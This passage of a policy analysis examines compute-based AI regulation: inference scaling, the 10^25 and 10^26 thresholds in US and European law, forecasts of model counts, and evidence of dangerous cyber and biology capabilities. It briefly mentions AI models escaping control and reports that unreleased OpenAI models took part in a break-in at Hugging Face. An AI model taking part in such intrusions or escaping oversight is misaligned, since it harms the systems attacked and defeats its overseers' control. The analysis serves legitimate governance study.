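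Much of the support for these rates comes from narrow tests. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many samples helped as much as five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, 1,000 times more inference helped as much as over 100 times more training. Both tests used best-of-N sampling on problems with checkable answers. Villalobos and Atkinson declined to give precise numbers for the general case because the trade varies between techniques and fields. They offered only a rule of thumb of about one power of ten per technique.

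Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme, tested how well extra tokens make up for less training compute in newer models. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives this gap as 1.4 powers of ten, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 powers of ten. The gap in operations is probably smaller still. If active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as they do under the Chinchilla recipe, the smaller model uses about a third as many operations per token, which reduces the factor of 14 to about 4.5.

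How well extra tokens make up for less training compute depends on the task. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as its smaller counterpart, gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla finds that larger models generally benefit more on harder tasks, which are the ones regulators worry about. This limits how far a model trained below the compute threshold can make up the difference by using more tokens.

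He also finds a plateau in every half-year of data since the approach began, although the number of tokens that models can use before reaching it has generally grown. On this evidence, inference scaling raises a model's effective training compute by only one or two powers of ten. However, the data are thin, and the training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates. His analysis also leaves out repeated sampling and selection, which gave o3's preview its extra 12 points.

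These rates may not hold for tasks whose solutions can't be checked quickly. Ord expects inference scaling to help most where a solution is objectively verifiable or the work takes a person a long time. Finding a software vulnerability meets both conditions. Culturing a pathogen requires physical experiments, and generating more written attempts can't show whether any of them would work.

### Token budgets in cyber tests

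The best evidence on a dangerous ability comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reports that success on its suite of narrow cyber tasks rose steadily with the compute budget for each task. About 8% of the tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some required up to 50 million. The latest models did better still with more than 100 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

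AISI also found that smaller compute budgets gave misleading results outside its own suite. Across seven benchmarks, more compute raised success rates by up to 25%, and newer models gained disproportionately, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

Other tests found smaller gains from larger budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports tests of models on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens. One model reached the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget brought almost no improvement. Reaching the limit showed only that the model was still working on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose unevenly with both money and tokens, while a larger budget brought no meaningful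 improvement on a benchmark of defensive security work. If that pattern held more widely, heavy spending would favour attackers, but two benchmarks are too few to establish it.

These results fit together if extra budget matters most for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Below that edge, a small budget is enough. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the narrow suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Far above the edge, models fail even with more tokens. Token use may also be rising partly because models are taking on longer tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates this from spending more effort on the same task, since longer tasks also take a human longer.

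### Ord's argument about governance

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses what inference scaling means for regulators. He gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. Its training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with 100 times the threshold. At Pistillo and Villalobos's rates, this is plausible for mathematics and coding, but in other areas the gains usually level off before that point. Ord acknowledges these plateaus but argues that companies are finding ways to push them back.

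Some of the consequences he describes would help regulators. If a new model needs 100 times more compute per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies when it is first ready, so its initial effects are smaller. The first systems to match people at a job may cost more than the people do, which would give governments time to study the systems. Stolen or downloadable parameters are also worth less if they are expensive to run.

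The high cost of inference doesn't protect against an attacker who needs only a few successes. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon doesn't have to serve millions of customers, and can pay to run a model at a very high inference setting on a handful of questions. Inference scaling therefore increases the number of models good enough to help them. Ord adds that inference can run in many scattered data centres, whereas a large training run benefits from having its chips in one place. Monitoring the biggest sites would therefore reveal less.

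In Ord's other scenario, a developer uses heavy inference inside training by letting a model think at length, training a new version to give the same answers quickly, and repeating the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its final network was rated 3,055 when choosing moves without search and 5,185 with it, compared with 3,739 for the earlier AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Ord notes that no laboratory has visibly made this work for language models. In Europe the compute would count as training, but the developer's internal models could become much more capable before outsiders knew. Ruiloba Portilla cannot observe such a loop either, but he finds the conditions for one, since developers increasingly train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla recipe suggests, which makes generating training data cheaper.

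### Does the cost confine heavy use to a few operators?

Pistillo and Villalobos themselves offer the main reply to these worries. Evading a threshold through inference may be bad business, because the developer saves once on training but pays more for every answer. A company serving millions of people would do better to train a larger model. Heavy use of inference compute would then stay with a few well-funded operators, whom a government could supervise.

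This argument holds for volume but is much weaker for a single determined user. According to *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a third-party summary of the work by AISI and Irregular, a run of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and $60 at most. Even at $60 each, a thousand runs would cost $60,000, far less than Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $7 million for a training run at the European threshold.

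The cost of reaching a given capability is also falling, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year according to a February 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. If o3's high setting followed the general trend, work that cost $4,560 on one puzzle would cost between $46 and $182 two years later.

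Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow because models below some size may lack general ability, and because distilled models do better on benchmarks than in practice. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is much faster, with the cost of running a fixed set of benchmarks falling 73-fold a year. But his weighted average drops from 32,000-fold to 27-fold when he excludes one capability level distorted by o1's high price, so only the direction is reliable.

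Concentration could still help with closed models, because the company that runs one can see which customer is using 50 million tokens on a single target. With an open-weight model, a user can rent chips from any cloud company or own them, and no provider sees the requests. Several open-weight models from the earlier comparison fall below the European threshold.

### Proposals to regulate use

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveys the European Act, the revoked American order and the United Kingdom's emerging, non-statutory code. All three tie their duties to training compute, and Ansari finds that none attaches a duty to inference. However, Ord points out that the European code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk. This requirement affects how a company tests a model the code already covers, but it doesn't extend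 the code to models below the training-compute threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting inference compute above the optimal level into equivalent training compute and adding it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 for inference. If its developer uses 10^15, the model counts as if it had been trained with 10^26 and crosses the European threshold. They describe the increase in inference compute as three powers of ten, though it is four.

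The baseline has a bigger problem. Under the Chinchilla recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^24 operations has about 90 billion parameters, and 10^11 operations is roughly what it needs to generate one token. An answer of 5,500 tokens would use 10^15. Taken literally, the rule would put most reasoning models of that size over the threshold for ordinary use. The paper also acknowledges that the rule would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where it would cover the hundreds of models trained with more than 10^23 operations and others trained with less. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot control how much compute its users apply.

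Ord suggests a threshold of 10^26 operations for pre-training and a lower one, around 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. One advantage is that developers know before release whether they have done such post-training. But nearly every leading model now receives it, so in practice the lower threshold would become the main one.

Ansari goes beyond thresholds and rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting use of the service itself. Fifteen use technology that commercial providers already run in production. They work only when the operator cooperates and users have low to medium skill, and none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, but controls on the platform around it can survive. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of the twenty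 agreed exactly on five. Monitoring use also raises a privacy problem that monitoring training doesn't, because the provider has to look at what individual customers ask.

The easiest change is to test models with the budgets and harnesses that a serious attacker would use. Ord recommends relying more on capability tests that assume large inference budgets. He thinks European law would allow a threshold based on such tests, because the Commission can already designate a model based on its capabilities. He writes that California's law, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, would not allow this.

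## The United States line at 10^26 operations and how many models cross it

The 10^26 figure in California's law first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training or planning to train a model above that line had to tell the federal government about it, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 in under 12 days. Both numbers were provisional, and the order told the Commerce Department to write its own definitions later.

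At the time, the line was above every known model. GPT-4's estimated total was a fifth of it, and Google's Gemini Ultra, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* treats as the largest model of 2023, was at half. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released the following month. The order therefore ended before the public could use any model above its line, though a company training one before the revocation would have had to report it.

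The Biden administration used the number again in January 2025 to identify "controlled models" in an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. In May, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. By then, state legislators had also begun using the number.

### The same number in the states

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to take care to prevent mass harm and to keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who failed.

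The $100 million condition would also have drifted. As computing got cheaper, it would have exempted larger and larger training runs, even as better methods made runs of any given size more capable. Heim and Koessler estimated in mid-2024 that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26. By their figures, the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so the same sum would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 after one doubling.

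Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. His objection to the threshold still applies, since neither bill covers a dangerous small model. The bills differ mainly in the consequences of crossing it. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, so a badly placed threshold does less damage than it would have under SB 1047's liability rules.

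California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't lower its total by using integer arithmetic. New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, which included a clause on distilled models, but now uses California's. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same definition. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that SB 315 adds third-party audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

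In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* explains that such drafts are meant to collect comments before a bill is introduced. The 269-page draft also used California's definition, and DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that it could override the three state laws on frontier developers. In July its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft.

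| Rule | Compute line | Money condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | none | revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | training cost over $100 million | vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 10^26 | compute cost over $100 million | amended March 2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | $500 million revenue, for the strictest duties | law |
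| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | as in California | law |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | as in California | law |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | 10^26 | as in California | discussion draft |

The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. The 10^26 figure remains because each drafter copied the last one, and three years of better training methods have changed the capability it corresponds to. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer in October 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 using only 3.7 × 10^24. The states have no quick way to update their thresholds. SB 53 only requires an annual reassessment, while the European Commission can amend its threshold itself.

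### Why the laws also look at revenue

SB 53 requires every developer of a model above 10^26 operations to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. The strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

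The filter matters because a start-up can now afford a 10^26 run. Such a run costs about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price and about $160 million at DeepSeek-V3's actual cost per operation, and investors have given young AI companies far more than that. Such a company may have a few dozen staff and hardly any sales, and lawmakers did not want to give it the same compliance work as a company like Google.

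Revenue is a proxy for a developer's ability to pay for compliance, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. If a company with no product trained the most dangerous model in the world, it would face only California's lighter duties until its sales grew. Since the full rules apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue conditions, each condition can exclude dangerous models that the other would cover. The revenue condition therefore reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion.

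A more ambitious idea is to regulate mainly companies rather than models. Much of the danger comes from companies using unreleased models internally, storing weights that thieves want, and training teacher models that the public never sees, rather than from a single finished model. According to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware, unreleased OpenAI models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Duties to keep weights secure, protect whistleblowers or report an escaped agent make more sense when applied to a company than to a model.

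A rule based on total research spending would also be less likely to give the wrong result when a company changes its training method, as OpenAI did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It would avoid the arguments over whether to count fine-tuning, synthetic data or a teacher model, and a small firm could tell from its own accounts that it was exempt.

There are good reasons not to rely on company size alone, though. A carmaker might spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software and never build a general-purpose model. V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, so a company with modest total spending can publish a strong model, particularly if that model learns from someone else's. Foreign developers may not publish accounts that an American official could check. Combining a spending test with a compute line would exclude the carmaker but would still miss a strong model trained cheaply.

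Anthropic has tended to favour rules of this kind. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier proposal that would have covered companies with roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The legislative outline that Dario Amodei published on 30 November 2026 also focuses on what companies do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes independent evaluators working inside laboratories with "employee-like access", and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

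### The federal bill at 10^25

Anthropic (2026) set out a more specific rule in its Advanced AI Framework in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. The spending test closes the gap in the California filter because it would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but has no customers.

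The compute line of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in the state laws that Anthropic had supported. The company says the thresholds reflect its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", which states the fixed-level aim. It adds that dangerous models may need fewer operations over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. None of this explains why the number should be 10^25 rather than, say, 3 × 10^25.

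According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei called for stronger rules because he thought transparency requirements were no longer enough. He argued that the effects of Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity showed that frontier models already carry real risks.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, describes the main provisions of a draft bill that became public in October. Developers would test their models and hire outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge could do so only if a disaster was foreseeable and close at hand, would cause losses above $1 billion or kill or badly hurt over 50 people,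 and would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

David Sacks, a venture investor who had been the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked the compute threshold the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of his post, in which he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his complaints that the cutoff is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used to train the leading models, and that small developers would find the fixed costs harder to absorb than rich laboratories.

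No developer has published a training total that confirms the claimed 10^27 operations, but the figure is plausible. If the largest run was 10^26 when Grok 3 appeared, fourfold annual growth would put the largest at about 1.2 × 10^27 by the end of November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips, at the H100's speed and 50% utilisation, would need nearly eight months to perform 10^27 operations, while chips three times as fast would need about eleven weeks. These calculations support 10^27 as a guess about the single largest run, not as a typical figure for leading models. A leading model can take less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did, and outsiders estimate that GPT-4.5, itself a very large run, took between 2 and 6 × 10^26 operations.

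His point about cost depends on the revenue and spending test, which his figures leave out. A start-up that spends $16 million on a run of 10^25 operations would have no obligations under the June framework unless it also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the combined compute and financial test as covering only a small number of companies.

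It is less certain that the bill has the same filter. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the two money conditions as part of the framework but does not list them as terms of the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that the bill keeps the filter. Amodei had made a similar defence in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that, in reply to Sacks, he said that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempt companies below a revenue or training-spending cutoff, and that the company tries to slow the frontier firms while helping smaller competitors.

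Sacks's objection is stronger as a claim about what will happen "eventually." A training run of 10^25 operations gets cheaper every year, and the $500 million revenue threshold rises with inflation but not with the growth of the AI market. As more software companies sell AI features and train their own models, more of them will meet both thresholds. The compute threshold will then exclude few companies of that size, and coverage will depend almost entirely on revenue. The companies affected would be successful businesses, not tiny startups, but there could be many of them.

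The draft may not let officials correct this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the draft's rulemaking power "almost nonexistent" and the FRONTIER Act's very strong. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that with state laws overridden, only Congress could tighten the rules. If the same holds for the compute line, the draft omits the annual review in Anthropic's own framework, and a number that its drafters expect to become outdated would remain in force until Congress passed another law.

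Safety advocates criticized other parts of the draft, mainly the high bar for blocking a model and the override of state law. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs work, saying that the company would revise the override and that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came straight from California law. Those figures are harm thresholds that would determine when a court may act, while the compute line determines who has to run the tests.

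Sacks and Anthropic disagree mostly because they have different aims. Sacks asks whether a model trained with 10^25 operations is at the frontier, and it plainly isn't. Anthropic asks whether such a model could be dangerous, which doesn't depend on how it compares in size with the leading models. By the drift calculation above, a model in 2026 needs fewer than 10^25 operations to match the capability that Biden's line originally represented, so someone who wants the threshold to track a fixed level of capability could object that Anthropic's number is too high.

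### Counting the models

Epoch AI counted about 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and more than 30 by the middle of 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives about 30 for April 2025, including two above 10^26. These are outsiders' estimates of publicly known models.

Kumar and Manning project that a median of 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. For 10^25, their median is 165 models, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

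Kumar and Manning start with the total compute available for AI. In one source, it grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the training compute in Epoch AI's database grew by a factor of 6.3 a year from 2017 to 2023. They give the lower figure three times the weight, which they admit is subjective, and get a growth factor of about 4.1 a year. They then assume that developers use 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026 to train models for public release, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

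The forecast then divides the training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023. Models ten times as large receive, in total, about ten times as much compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra took 90% of training compute, and models in the next band down took about 9%. The forecast also depends on the share of each year's compute that goes into the largest run, which has ranged from 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022 to 46% for GPT-3 in 2020.

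These assumptions reduce, with a little simplification, to a short formula. If the largest run has size M and takes a share s of the year's training compute, the number of new models that year above a line X is about

N = (1 / s) × ln(M / X).

The logarithm explains most of the forecast. In each year that the largest run grows fourfold, 1.39 / s more models cross a fixed line than in the year before, or about nine more at s = 15%. The yearly number therefore rises steadily, and the total rises faster and faster.

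The formula also bears on the dispute over the federal bill. Each year, a line ten times lower catches ln(10) / s more new models than the higher line, or about 15 more when s is 15%, however large the biggest run has become. The published medians fit this well. The gap between the two lines was 28 models in April 2025 and would be 84 at the end of 2028, an increase of 56 in 44 months, or about 15 a year. But the lower line caught fifteen times as many models as the higher one in April 2025 and would catch only twice as many at the end of 2028. Moving from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore have been a drastic change in 2025 and will be a fairly modest one in 2028, at least in the proportional increase in models covered.

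These figures use no counts from after mid-2025. A straight line from the April 2025 counts to the 2028 medians would give about 90 models above 10^25 operations and 37 above 10^26 in December 2026. The forecast curves upward, so its values for that date are somewhat lower.

Epoch AI forecasts that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 81 by the end of 2028 could lie on the same curve. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because Kumar and Manning fitted their model to Epoch AI's data.

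The database includes only notable models, meaning those with many citations or users, a high training cost, record performance or historical importance. It omits large models that went unnoticed, so the medians are probably a little low. But not every model above a line is covered by the corresponding law. Some Chinese models never reach the European or American market, the European rules may not apply to an image or video generator, and firms may avoid releasing a model where it would bring them new duties. Companies that modify someone else's model could add to the number the laws cover.

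A count of models also overstates the number of regulated companies, since one laboratory may release several large models in a year. The Center for Data Innovation complains that a line meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. Those models would belong to far fewer developers, and under the state laws only developers with $500 million in revenue would have the full set of duties. A company that already has a safety framework can apply much of it to its next model. The growing count is a bigger problem for a regulator that has to examine every model, as the Joint Research Centre's experts wanted in Europe.

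### Lines that follow the largest model

Kumar and Manning also tried a "frontier-connected threshold", a moving line of the kind the Joint Research Centre's experts suggested for Europe, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. The number of new models above it hardly changes from 2025 to 2028, with a median of 14 to 16 a year and a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

If X is always M / 10, the size of the largest run cancels out of the formula, which gives ln(10) / s every year. The table compares this with a fixed line, assuming that s is 15% and that the largest run starts at ten times the line and grows fourfold each year.

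| Year | Largest run, as a multiple of the fixed line | New models above the fixed line | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 160 | 34 | 15 |
| 4 | 640 | 43 | 15 |

If Sacks is right about 10^27, the current United States line of 10^26 is close to the first row. A line at 10^25 would be between the second and third rows, with about 31 new models a year.

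The stable count depends on s, the largest run's share of all training compute, which measures how concentrated the industry is. If that share were half, the relative line would catch about five models a year. If it were 5%, which would mean that many developers were training at the top scale, the line would catch 46. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to reach that scale, so the count may well rise for a reason unrelated to model size.

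This rule is still attractive for a regulator that has a small staff and aims to cover only frontier models, because it would have kept the list short without new legislation. But it drops every model that the frontier has left behind. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold in a year, from 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 operations. The line would rise from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, and GPT-4.5 would drop off the list if the lower estimates of its compute are right, although the model had not changed. A new model with the same abilities, trained with better methods at 10^26, would never be listed.

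A line set at a tenth of the largest training run also misses strong models that used comparatively little compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of Sacks's figure, so the line would be about ten times too high to include it. The model also falls below a fixed line at 10^25, but only by 3%.

Applying the law would also require knowing the size of the largest run, and OpenAI has not published Astra's. A company planning a model of 2 × 10^26 operations could not work out whether the law would apply, because that would depend on a competitor's secret, and the competitor might finish a larger run before the company finished its own. The regulator would have to collect the totals in confidence and announce a number in advance, perhaps once a year. This would mean publishing a rough estimate of the largest run, and the estimate would depend on that run's developer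 having reported it truthfully.

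## Which models above and below the lines have shown dangerous capabilities

A regulator can't tell from the number of models above a threshold whether any of them is dangerous. Barnett argues that a training threshold must ensure that any model a developer can train below it is non-dangerous. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either.

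The table near the end of this section sorts models by whether their training compute is above or below a line and whether the developer or a government tester has published a finding of danger. A line rightly catches a model above it if there is such a finding, and needlessly catches it if there isn't. It misses a model below it if there is such a finding, and rightly leaves it out if there isn't.

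### What developers have declared

A company's announcement that its model has reached a capability threshold in the company's safety policy is the closest thing to an official finding of danger, although the company is judging its own product.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. These are meant for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical education obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this capability, though it had not established that the model did. In one of the company's tests, people who answered planning questions on paper scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as without it.

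That July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which means it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In February 2026, also as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first with High capability in cybersecurity.

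In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, and in September it designated the model as Critical. The company's 2025 framework reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic's determination for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, concerned chemical and biological weapons.

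A precautionary determination means that a company's tests could no longer show that a model was safe, which is weaker than showing that it was dangerous. The legal thresholds didn't prompt the two 2025 determinations, which the companies made under their own policies before the European duties took effect that August.

There is also independent evidence of cyberattack capability from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models on simulated attacks on corporate networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish, after Claude Mythos Preview. The institute concluded that the recent gains were not confined to one company's models.

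### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology is harder to judge, because a model can know a lot without being able to guide a beginner through the lab work. On written tests with open-ended chemistry and biology questions, models first matched UK AISI's expert baseline in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave them either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for making a virus. The staff assessing the results did not know which group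 each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, that gap was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%.

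The trial had only nine successes on its main measure, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An analysis that pooled all five tasks after the results were in estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further through the work, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

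The trial is fairly good evidence that the models did not give novices very large help at that time, but poor evidence that they gave none. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 with its safety classifiers switched off, five weeks after Anthropic had put it under stricter safeguards. Anthropic's paper exercise and this laboratory trial measured different things, and the trial produced the lower figure.

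Hong and colleagues suggest that novices cannot recognise a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with some training, or novices using later models, might benefit more, so the researchers warn against using their figure as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

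Opus 4 therefore counts only provisionally as a correctly flagged model. The gap between test scores and practical help should be smaller for cyberattacks, because the model can carry out the attack itself.

### Models above 10^25 with no such finding

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. Claude Opus 4 was the only one whose developer had made the kind of determination described above. The others include GPT-4, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and xAI's Grok-3. Three of them, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video.

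Calling the European line needless for the 32 of 33 models with no reported finding of dangerous abilities would be too harsh. Many developers never published a serious test for such abilities, so a model may lack a finding only because nobody looked. If models reached UK AISI's expert baseline in 2024, some of the models on the list had relevant knowledge that their developers never reported as a concern. The European law also targets the most advanced models, and several of these were among them at release, whether or not they were dangerous.

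Epoch AI's method could bias the list in the opposite direction. It reviewed releases from developers known to have enough chips, then searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above 10^25. Both searches could have missed a large but mediocre model from a less familiar company, and such a model is the most likely to be harmless. Epoch AI also found 22 models that were probably below the line but that it couldn't confidently rule out.

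The list has two models above the American line of 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. One of the two had a determination, a much higher rate than one in 33, but two models are too few to establish anything. Opus 4 may also have been below the line, because Epoch AI calls its 1.5 × 10^26 figure for the model speculative and thinks the true total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

### Two open-weight models in cyber tests

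UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) provides the best evidence about models near or below the European line. It reports that two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

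One of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that need ten or more years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

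The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the cyber frontier at the time. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders.

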